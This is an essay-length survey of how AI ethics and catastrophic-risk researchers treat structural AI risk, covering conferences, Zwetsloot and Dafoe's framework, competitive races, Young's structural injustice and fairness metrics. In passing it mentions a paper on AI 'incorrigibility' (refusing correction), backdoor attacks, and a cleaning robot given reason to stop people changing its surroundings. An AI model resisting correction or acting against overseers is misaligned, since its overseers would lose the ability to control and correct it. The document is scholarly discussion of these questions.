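# Structural AI risk as common ground between AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers

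## Two research communities and three kinds of AI risk

Structural AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence does harm through the incentives and institutions people act within, even when no system malfunctions and nobody intends harm. Two groups of researchers work with such ideas. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems that organisations already use. Catastrophic-risk researchers, better known as the AI safety community, study how advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower very large numbers of people. The two groups have been on bad terms for much of the 2020s. But since 2019 some catastrophic-risk researchers have attributed risk to social structure, as many fairness scholars had done for years, and that raised the prospect of common ground.

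### AI ethics and its conferences

AI ethics draws on computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces its approach to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies (STS). STS is the social study of how people make science and technology, who those people are, and how their work affects everyone else. Its influence shows in the word "sociotechnical", which appears throughout the AI ethics literature. A sociotechnical view treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. A sociotechnical study of a bank's lending model, for example, would cover the model's code and accuracy, the old loan records the bank fed into it, the staff who act on its output and the applicant's chance of appeal.

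The field has two main conferences, both of which first met in February 2018. One is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). It began as FAT* at New York University's law school, with 17 peer-reviewed papers, and took its present name after the 2020 meeting, according to a historical note by FAccT. In 2026 it received 985 submissions and accepted 325, according to its programme chairs (FAccT, 2026). They classed 115 of the accepted papers as primarily about evaluation and 40 under "power and practice", the heading for work on power relations that draws on history, sociology and anthropology. Papers under the other headings can deal with power too, but a lot of the work at FAccT is measurement rather than social theory.

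The other conference is the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which first met in New Orleans. The ninth is scheduled for 12 to 14 October 2026 in Malmö, Sweden, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024) by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

A paper that won a prize at the first FAT* illustrates the kind of question people in this field ask. Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues studied a risk-prediction model that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had introduced in its child protection service to help hotline staff decide which reports of maltreatment to follow up. They asked, in effect, whether such a tool treats families fairly. Answering that requires statistics, because a score can err more often for one group than for another, and knowledge of the setting, because staff may follow the score or overrule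 it. In a press release that FAccT still hosts, Sorelle Friedler, one of the programme committee's chairs, praised the paper for combining the two.

### Research on catastrophic risk

Roytburg and Miller begin their sketch of AI safety with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both wrote about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and both treated it as an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Bostrom argued that the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad, so people should work on alignment before anyone builds such a machine. In this literature, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and cause extinction.

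Much of the field's direction came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some of them also believe in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. They reason that vastly more people may live in the future than are alive today. If so, even a small chance of extinction matters a great deal, because extinction would prevent all of those future lives as well as end the present ones.

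The technical research agenda came later and was much more ordinary in tone. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. Their running example was an office cleaning robot. In their best-known puzzle, a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because nothing in its reward depends on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage electrical sockets, walls and other things, and nobody can list them all. The designer could instead penalise any change from the room's starting state, but then the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Researchers in this community typically study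 questions like how to make a machine leave alone what its designer forgot to mention, which was still an open problem in 2016.

Roytburg and Miller connect the broken vase to human extinction through Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up everything else to make paperclips. In both cases the mistake is an objective that gives no weight to what the designer left out, and only the machine's power differs. Amodei and colleagues preferred not to argue this way because they thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

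They also wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy, economics and policy, but set it aside as a different class of problem. That was a reasonable way to limit a paper, but it leaves a gap. Their definition of an accident depends on what the designer intended, so if a company gets exactly the system it wanted and that system hurts people, the harm doesn't count as an accident.

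Catastrophic-risk research has no counterpart to FAccT or AIES. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the ethics and safety literatures. For ethics, they used all 1,775 papers from the two conferences since 2018. For safety, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to the subject, and much of the newest work appears as preprints and blog posts, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an existing collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Any count comparing the two fields depends on choices like these about which papers to include.

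Their comparison of vocabulary fits the descriptions above. Terms for injustice, facial recognition and a lack of recourse (a person's means of contesting an automated decision) appeared only in the ethics papers. Only the safety papers had terms for catastrophic risk or for backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model.

### How far the labels hold

Both labels simplify, and the two communities have met. AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), the programme guide of the first AIES, lists among the sponsors two organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, as well as IBM Research and DeepMind Ethics & Society. The conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. The next morning, a session on value alignment included a paper by Ryan Carey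 on "incorrigibility", the failure of an AI system to accept correction from the people in charge of it. A session on bias and fairness followed immediately in the same room, also chaired by the economist Jason Furman. Other speakers discussed jobs, civil liberties and engineering standards, and most of them would be hard to place in either community.

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted the authors by the keywords that their papers matched. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were classed as "mixed", compared with about 18% of all 20,690 authors. The threshold was very low, since one keyword from the other side's list was enough to make an author mixed, and people who publish more have more chances to match one. The figures suggest that many regular contributors touch on both sets of topics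 at some point, but they don't show how many combine the two in their research.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to suppose that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist, or that everyone in AI ethics denies that AI systems are capable. The two communities' research problems can also overlap. In 2022, Vox described a typical AI ethics concern, a system that refuses women the credit limits it would grant to men with identical qualifications, and then called alignment "the problem of AI bias writ (terrifyingly) large". Its reasoning was that in both cases people hand decisions to systems they do not fully understand and cannot always audit. An ethics researcher might well reply that the lender could understand its model perfectly and still be content to use it.

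### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Until 2019, writers on AI policy tended to divide the risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed adding a structural perspective. Their terms appear often below.

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something.

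Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use AI unethically or maliciously, such as a fraudster who sends fake audio of a real person to trick victims into handing over their passwords.

Structural risk is the risk of harm from the way AI and its social environment shape each other. For example, AI can make personal data so easy to collect and sell that people gradually lose their privacy.

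The privacy case shows how structural risks differ from the other two kinds. The software works, and every company may be acting within the law and much as its competitors do. If one company collects less data, its rivals carry on, and the public is hardly better off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's central argument is that when a problem arises from the situation actors are in, changing one actor's behavior may do very little to solve it.

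A single event can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, a fraudster may use a tool that a firm rushed to release because a competitor was about to release something similar. The fraud is misuse, but it also has a structural cause. The three terms are better for classifying causes than events, and much of the later disagreement is about which cause deserves the attention.

### A possible meeting point

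The older account of AI catastrophe assumes that somebody will build a superintelligence and that it will then act against the people who built it. Many AI ethics researchers accept neither assumption. The 2026 FAccT call for papers excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" from the conference's scope, but it lists "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" among its topics, so the organisers were willing to consider some safety work. A structural account of AI risk doesn't depend on either assumption. Researchers can start from pressures that anyone can already observe, such as competition between firms or a regulator with too few staff, and ask where they lead as AI spreads.

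The vocabulary also suggested common ground. In its statement of purpose, FAccT asks for work on "economic incentive structures" and the "distribution of power", phrases that would fit in an essay on structural risk. The call for AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) covers power asymmetries, concentrated control and institutional entrenchment, and lists fairness and bias alongside the control, alignment and oversight of AI systems.

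On the safety side, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the work on AI policy, because these scholars study how segregation, war or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily intending it. Some years later, a workshop brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. One of its organisers, the philosopher Seth Lazar, said in his opening remarks that the best hope of setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power relations (Stanford HAI, 2024).

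Still, a shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a shared concern. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about structure with rival states and nuclear deterrence in mind, along with monopolies and lost jobs. The FAccT statement is about credit, insurance, parole and immigration, and about the gap between individuals and the large organisations that hold their data. Rival states may all lose from a war that none of them wanted, so they all have something to gain from an agreement. A firm that profits from its hold over people's data has no such reason to give it up. People can describe both situations in terms of "incentives and power" and still want very different things done about them.

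One community can also invite the other to an event without collaborating with it. FAccT's community events in Montréal included an "AI Safety Social" on the evening of 27 June 2026, meant to put the conference's sociotechnical work in conversation with the wider AI safety community. The Political Economy and Algorithms Collective was meeting at another venue that same evening to discuss class struggle and the material conditions of computing.

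Whether structural risk became common ground therefore depends on whether the two sides meant the same thing by it, whether they worked together, and whether they came to trust each other. One does not guarantee the others, since people can share a theory without ever writing a paper together, or support the same law for opposite reasons. Shared meaning should be evident in the causes each side names and the remedies it asks for, and cooperation in joint papers, institutions and campaigns. Trust is harder to observe, and most of the evidence for it is in what researchers have written about one another's motives.

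## The structural perspective in catastrophic-risk research, 2019–2024

Zwetsloot and Dafoe came to AI from the study of international security. In February 2019, when they published their article on Lawfare, a website about national security law and policy, Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale. Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and had earlier studied reputation and honour as motives for war. Scholars of international security often explain a war more by the situation the states were in than by the character of their leaders, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained AI risk in much the same way.

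### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that analysts who sort risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before a harm, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Governments and companies then focus on that step too, by writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culprits. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and someone could have intervened earlier.

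Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped to cause it. Mobilisation ran on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and could not mobilise partially, and many of the decisions that led to war were defensive ones taken under uncertainty. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, so a search for accidents or misuse would miss their role. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but they needed the case only to show how a technology could do harm in this way.

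Social scientists call this kind of cause "structure" and contrast it with "agency", which is what individuals choose to do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the two by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. People worried about misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or take away their access, while people worried about accidents want a more patient or competent engineer. Both groups assume that the danger would fall a lot if one agent behaved differently. People who take the structural perspective assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

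### An invented example with five firms

An example with invented numbers illustrates the test. Suppose five competing firms are each about to release an AI system, and each has an independent 30% chance of releasing it undertested. Suppose also that one undertested release is enough for a disaster. The chance that no firm releases an undertested system is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one undertested release is about 83%.

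If one firm becomes perfectly careful, the risk falls by only seven percentage points, to 76%, because the probability that the other four all hold back is 0.7 to the power of four, or about 24%. A rule that cuts every firm's chance to 5% lowers the risk to 23%. Even four perfectly careful firms would not match the rule, because the fifth would still carry a 30% risk on its own.

In a real race the firms would also react to each other. If the four rivals see an opening when the careful firm slows down, and each one's chance of rushing rises to 35%, the total comes to 82% and the careful firm has achieved almost nothing. If they relax because the race is less tight, and each one's chance falls to 20%, the total is 59%. Estimating the effect of one firm's restraint therefore requires knowing which reaction is more likely.

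The result also depends on the kind of harm. If each bad release hurts only the releasing firm's own customers, the relevant measure is the expected number of bad releases, which falls by one fifth, from 1.5 to 1.2, when one firm reforms. Similarly, a lender that stops discriminating greatly helps its own applicants, whatever its rivals do. The one-agent test gives its most striking results for disasters that need only one trigger, which are the disasters that catastrophic-risk researchers worry about most.

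### From AI to its surroundings and back

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the influence ran in both directions. AI can also change the situation that decision-makers face, and their main example was nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Better data collection and processing might let a state track and destroy enemy submarines and missiles that had once been secure. An enemy that feared this would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI. They left open how plausible the scenario was.

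In the other direction, existing pressures affect how people build and use AI, as the two authors argued about a fatal Uber crash in 2018. They also quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on autonomous weapons. Work knew that such weapons could fail dangerously, and he thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. But an adversary could reason the same way, and then both sides would have weapons that neither had wanted to build first.

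The remedy in such cases is an institution that changes everyone's behaviour together. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this, and the usual obstacle is that the regulator lacks money or competence. Countries have no authority above them. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, a new international norm needs a common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish violators. The rule in the five-firm example would require all four. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which showed that even rivals had sometimes established such norms.

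### How far the article reached towards social science

In their invitation to social scientists and historians, they complained that these scholars, economists aside, had been slow to pay attention to AI. But people who studied how AI interacts with social institutions could already meet at FAccT, which had started a year earlier.

The article's treatment of discrimination is odder. Zwetsloot and Dafoe included segregation in their list of unintended harms, but a paragraph later they wrote that efforts within a single company or country are appropriate for "risks such as accidental algorithmic bias". They thus treated segregation as structural but bias in software as an accident that one firm could fix. Fairness scholars were already explaining bias by social structure, and the article's own test could have led to the same view. If every lender in a city trains its model on records shaped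 by the same inequality, and only one lender corrects its model, most applicants will still face the same bias at the others.

Segregation is also an awkward example of a harm that can arise without anyone wanting it, because legislators in the United States and South Africa deliberately wrote much of it into law. A theory focused on outcomes nobody wants will be hard to apply to arrangements that some people want and profit from.

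### Competition and the loss of values

In 2020 Dafoe extended the argument from safety to other things people care about. A developer in a tight race will cut corners on safety when safety reduces performance, and he argued that it will also compromise any other value that gets in the way of winning. He called this value erosion and suggested that global economic competition might already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. He feared that in the long run competition could spread countries, companies or autonomous AIs with bad values and make those values permanent. Later work on gradual disempowerment took up a similar worry.

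This brought him much closer to the concerns of AI ethics. But he had two reasons to care about inequality. It was a loss in itself, and it was also an existential risk factor, meaning something that indirectly raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, for instance by making governments less competent. If inequality did not affect the odds of catastrophe, the second reason would disappear, but a fairness scholar would care about inequality just as much.

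One reader objected that competition often rewards safety, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby products. The reader argued that competition makes AI less safe only because an unsafe system harms third parties. Dafoe replied that he meant the developer's safety, and perhaps the world's, not the customer's. He added that people in a race can accept more danger even when they alone would bear it. His model was an all-pay auction, in which losing bidders also pay. In the simplest version, two bidders value the prize equally, and their combined bids equal its value on average.

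If the reader was right, it would be enough to make developers pay for the damage they cause, whereas Dafoe's view implied that they would still put too much into winning and that someone would have to limit the race itself.

### A way of looking or a class of risk

As the term spread, people began to use it in different ways. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) tried to clear this up in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They held that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural. One can ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing the incentives behind it would help.

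They still found it useful to talk about two groups of risks, which match the two directions of influence in the 2019 article. The first is AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers' reputations may depend on publishing, so they release language models that other people use for mass misinformation. In a more extreme case, competent and well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI systems because they can't otherwise stay competitive. The second is "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause, such as a dangerous advance in biotechnology that AI speeds up. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse.

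Clarke later doubted that the exercise had been worthwhile, writing in the comments that it "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". He now thought the important point was that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. That is a sensible way to describe an event, but it leaves out the one-agent test, which policymakers can use to decide whether to work on one firm or on all of them.

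The warning against treating structure as a category had little effect. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe and lists accident, misuse and structural risks as things that organisations need to manage. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) treats structural risks as one of four kinds of risk, and describes those of AI agents as "mostly theoretical". That description makes sense only if structural risk is a class of events that may or may not have happened yet, rather than a perspective on risk.

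Treating structural risk as a separate category can also lead to double counting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts scored a list of risks and could revise their scores after reading each other's comments. "Competitive dynamics" was a separate item on the list. One expert revised their scores for it after deciding that quite severe harms could be traced to competition, through corner-cutting on safety and pressure to deploy. If so, some of the same catastrophes may also belong under other items, and the scores can't simply be added together.

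### Who is to blame

By 2023 some researchers wanted to abandon the split between accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher Krueger (2023) called it a harmful meme. He thought the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI was structural, like climate change. In his view, "accident" excuses developers, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He thought "misuse" suggests a villain who intended exactly what happened. Krueger wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit.

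Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Krueger that "accident" and "structural" had the opposite connotations for him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounded to him as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric but still thought "structural" often described reality better. He worried that without the term, people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

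Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended the old distinction for a different reason. Newcomers tend to assume that talk of AI killing everyone means someone wants that to happen, and he needed a short way to say that he meant cases where nobody does. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggests a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness and negligence down to accident, where nobody could have been expected to know.

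The legal scale helps separate blame from the question of what would reduce the risk. In the five-firm example, every firm that knowingly takes a 30% chance is reckless, and a court could hold each of them responsible. Yet reforming only one of them, whichever it is, leaves the risk at 76%. The one-agent test does not imply that nobody is at fault.

Other writers made blamelessness part of the idea, which suggests that Shah had understood the term correctly. The forum post *What we're missing* defines structural risks as those where no individual actor or action "can be specifically blamed". Its main example is petroleum, whose effects include petrostates, microplastics and rising seas, though many people blame oil companies for some of these. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies a structural explanation inside the firm, where an organisation can complete every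 safety process and still drift towards failure, "not through negligence or malice". Krueger, by contrast, had wanted the structural view because he thought developers were negligent.

Two years after the exchange, Shah was first author and Dafoe a co-author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper defined structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This is the 2019 test with AI systems added to the list of agents. The paper's summary diagram describes the same harms as ones "where no single agent is at fault", so this definition too had come to include blamelessness.

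Shah and colleagues then left structural risks out of the paper's scope, because each such risk often needs its own approach and many call for new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily supply. They did say that technical work is only half of the picture, and that methods for aligning models could give regulators more options. But the paper gave developers a reason to set structure aside, using a test that Dafoe had helped to devise as a reason to study it. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. One firm's caution achieves little, but the careful firm in the five-firm example could also campaign for the rule.

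### Adding power

Researchers who discussed structure did not necessarily consider a wider range of harms. In the same thread, Krueger advised his colleagues to distinguish human extinction from the merely "unsavory things" people might do with AI, and to stay focused on extinction because the rest "easily becomes too political". Clarke and Whittlestone defined structural factors as incentives, which can explain why a firm cuts corners but not why the firm gets to decide instead of the people it affects.

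Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, put power into the definition. Kilian posted the paper in June 2024 and revised it in May 2025. In the revised text, structural risks are dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within a wider sociotechnical system, "including reciprocal chains of events, incentive structures, and power asymmetries". He sorted them into three categories:

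- Antecedent structural causes, where the surroundings come first. His example is the norm of open-sourcing software, which may lead developers to release a powerful model that nobody can recall.
- Antecedent AI system causes, where the technology comes first, as when social media algorithms change what people see and believe.
- Deleterious feedback loops, where each side keeps intensifying the other. Firms hurry to stay ahead, states invest for fear of falling behind, and the investment makes the firms hurry more.

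Kilian admitted that the order of causes is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". His emphasis on loops came from the study of complex systems, in which interactions among many parts produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts alone. Pilditch took the same approach in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), arguing that researchers had worried about people relying too much on a powerful AI system but had paid less attention to the chain of events that would lead to this dependence.

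Kilian identified trust, power and incentives as the drivers beneath the three categories, and traced them from individuals and companies up to states and the world. For instance, a company under market pressure may skip a safety standard, and a state that distrusts a rival may put untested AI into its weapons. AI ethics researchers would recognize some of this. Kilian cited Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, who argued that the rush to keep up in AI makes governments dependent on a few companies. He called this a subtle form of state capture. He also worried that journalists and watchdogs lack the access they need to audit military systems.

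Most of the power in Kilian's account, however, belongs to states, armies and the groups that might attack them. An "asymmetry" is usually a shift in the balance between attack and defence, or a new capability in the hands of a hostile group. The structural risk index he proposed has the same emphasis. It is modelled on the indices that governments and investors use to judge a country's stability, and its scores could feed simulations of how firms and states react to one another. Its four dimensions are how fast AI spreads, how far businesses and armed forces adopt it, whether policy improves or deteriorates, and how dependent people and organisations become. Kilian divided these into eight variables, but none of them records which groups of people end up worse off.

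## Structural explanation in fairness research and STS, 2011–2022

Kilian's index leaves out who ends up worse off, which is the question the political theorist Iris Marion Young started from. Her last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, came out in 2011, five years after her death, and was unfinished, according to a review of the same title in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The book is about matters like housing and sweatshops, not AI, but some fairness researchers later used her ideas to explain what was wrong with biased software. According to the survey article *Structural injustice*, the idea of an unjust social structure has a long history, and Young popularised the term "structural injustice" for it.

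On her definition, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people under "systematic threat of domination or deprivation", while giving other people power over them or a wide range of opportunities. Some people therefore gain from the injustice, unlike in the unwanted wars that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. It arises because many people and institutions pursue their own goals, "for the most part within the limits of accepted rules and norms".

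### A tenant with nobody to blame

Young's main example is a fictional tenant called Sandy, whom Young had already described in a lecture, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003). Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums, so she has to leave. The few flats near her work are very expensive. Most of the suburban ones she can afford are on the other side of the city, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car. She applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from her job. The landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there typically do. She no longer has the money and may soon be homeless.

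Nobody in the story breaks a rule, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help. Young still thought Sandy suffers an injustice. Sandy has a steady job and looks after her children, so her trouble isn't a personal failing. It isn't bad luck either, because anyone could predict that a city with a healthy property market and little non-profit housing will have too few decent, affordable flats. In the book, Young conceded that Sandy's earlier choices had contributed to her position, but thought this mattered little because she was asking whether anyone should be in such an insecure position.

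Young used "structure" to mean the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that people have to act within, including the roads that earlier planners built. People's actions also sustain these structures. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because others consider them better. When enough people act on that opinion, the suburbs get better schools and shops, some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money, and the opinion becomes true. A similar loop appears in the police records discussed below.

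### Responsibility without blame

Courts, and most people in daily life, assign responsibility by looking for someone whose voluntary act caused the harm. Young called this the liability model. She wanted to keep it for banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods and for landlords who let their buildings decay. But she thought it could not handle a general housing shortage, because thousands of buyers, lenders, planners and developers contribute to the shortage, and nobody can trace Sandy's eviction to any particular buyer's decision.

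For such cases she proposed a social connection model. Everyone whose actions feed into an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are at fault. The responsibility looks forward, to what people can do about the process, and they usually have to act together to meet it. An obvious complaint is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young answered that people's responsibilities differ, and in the book she listed four things to consider:

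- Power, or how much influence someone has over the process. A planning official has more than a tenant.
- Privilege, or how much someone benefits from it. A wealthy flat buyer may have little power, but can adapt to a change without serious hardship.
- Interest, or what someone stands to gain or lose from change. Tenants like Sandy have the strongest interest in it and often know best how the process works, so they share the responsibility too.
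- Collective ability, or whether people already belong to an organisation that can act, such as a union or a church.

Powerful people often have an interest in keeping things as they are, so Young expected that others would have to put pressure on them.

The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* argues that Young made the liability model look weaker than it is. She assumed that a person is liable only if the harm would have been absent, or smaller, without their act. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge, a court will hold both liable, even though the house would still have burned down if only one of them had lit a fire. The essay adds that blaming Nike for sweatshops helped to mobilise ordinary shoppers, whereas Young had feared that such blame would excuse them. This is a good objection to her treatment of blame, but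 it doesn't affect her explanation of how the shortage arises. Someone could accept that explanation while blaming far more people than she did.

### Why a fair score may not be enough

Researchers trying to make algorithms fair mostly began with statistics. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, illustrates their approach with COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant in the United States is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high risk about twice as often as white people. The tool's defenders replied that any given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, a property called calibration.

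Both sides can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those with high scores reoffend and 20% of those with low scores do. The scores then mean the same thing in both groups. If 50 people in the first group have high scores, 60 people in that group don't reoffend, and 20 of those 60 had high scores, an error rate of 33%. If only 20 people in the second group have high scores, 72 don't reoffend, and 8 of those 72 had high scores, an error rate of 11%. Researchers can argue at length about which measure to equalise, but neither measure explains why the first group has more high scores.

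In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) blamed abstraction, a habit that serves computer scientists well elsewhere. Engineers manage complicated systems by describing each part only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. They can then improve one part without thinking about the rest. Selbst and colleagues argued that this doesn't work for fairness, because whether a decision is fair depends on things outside the model. They drew on STS to describe five mistakes, which they called traps.

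The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A risk score may treat two groups alike while a judge follows it for one group and overrules it for the other. In the portability trap, designers reuse a tool in a setting it doesn't fit, such as by applying a definition of fairness from hiring to bail. The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can settle what fairness means, when people reasonably disagree about it and often care about the procedure as well as the result. The ripple effect trap is a failure to anticipate how people will change their behaviour in response to the tool. In the solutionism trap, designers never consider that the best solution may not involve technology.

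Selbst and colleagues advised engineers to focus more on the design process than on finished solutions, and to treat the people around the software as part of the system.

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, drew on law to raise a similar worry. She argued that fairness research had copied three weaknesses of anti-discrimination thinking. The first is the search for a bad actor. In computing, this may be a flawed dataset or a careless designer, and a team that removes it may believe it has solved the problem while the inequality behind the data continues. The second is looking at race and sex separately. An employer who hires Black men for the factory and white women for the office could pass a check on race and a check on sex without hiring any Black women. The third is looking only at disadvantage, which ignores how the same arrangements benefit other people.

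Hoffmann also complained that this way of thinking deals with a short list of goods, such as jobs and loans. Sharing these goods evenly can still leave in place the categories and hierarchies that made one group count for less. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education, quotes a related argument by Hanna and colleagues that researchers who compare error rates treat racial groups as interchangeable columns in a table, and so lose the fact that race is a hierarchy.

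In 2020 the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri argued in *Nature* that people should stop asking whether AI is good or fair and ask how it shifts power, because almost any system can be made to fit words as broad as "good" and "fair". If engineers made facial recognition equally accurate for every group, for example, it would be fairer by one measure, but the police would also be better able to track all of those groups. Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) cites Kalluri for the further danger that a fair algorithm can make an unjust institution look legitimate.

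### Kasirzadeh's borrower

Kasirzadeh, who later wrote about how smaller harms might add up to a catastrophe, brought Young's theory into this debate in detail, where others had only quoted Young briefly. Kasirzadeh's central case is a modern version of Young's Sandy. Mandy, a low-paid single mother, lives in a city where the well-paid employees of a large technology company are buying up property and driving up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She applies for a loan from a bank that uses the company's software. The company is under public pressure, so its ethicists have made the software satisfy a fairness metric. Mandy gets the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice.

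Mandy still can't afford to live there, and now she has a debt that she will probably struggle to repay. Kasirzadeh argued that most fairness metrics concern local distribution. They compare how one system distributes loans or errors among the people it assesses. They leave out the rents, wages and company influence over the city that cause Mandy's trouble. A company that satisfies a fairness metric and advertises the result may be engaged in "ethics washing", using a small technical change to deflect criticism. Kasirzadeh did not want to abandon metrics, and described structural and distributive justice as complements. But she wanted people who choose a metric to ask whether it does anything about the injustice they claim to address.

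Mandy's case is less purely structural than Sandy's. Kasirzadeh calls the company's effect on living conditions the key cause of the injustice, although she also says no single person need be to blame. If one company is the main cause, the old liability model might work fairly well, and making that company change could help a lot. The example therefore supports the claim that a fairness metric can miss the problem more than the claim that nobody in particular caused it.

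### How patrols create their own evidence

Police records are a clearer example. Suppose two districts, East and West, have equal crime. The police have 60 past crimes on record in East and 40 in West, perhaps because they used to patrol East more. They have one patrol, which always goes to the district with more records and adds one record a day. On the first day it goes to East, which then has 61 records, so it goes back the next day. After 100 days, East has 160 records and West still has 40. East's share has risen from 60% to 80% without any change in crime, and after 1,000 days it would be about 96%.

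Every record in this example is accurate, and the officers are doing their job. But no officers are in West to record anything, so the figures would be the same even if West had twice as much crime as East.

Few police forces would follow such a crude rule. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied a milder one, in which the police choose a district at random each day, with odds proportional to each district's share of the records. (Friedler and her co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian also worked on the paper about abstraction.) They modelled the process as an urn of coloured balls, say red for East's records and black for West's. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

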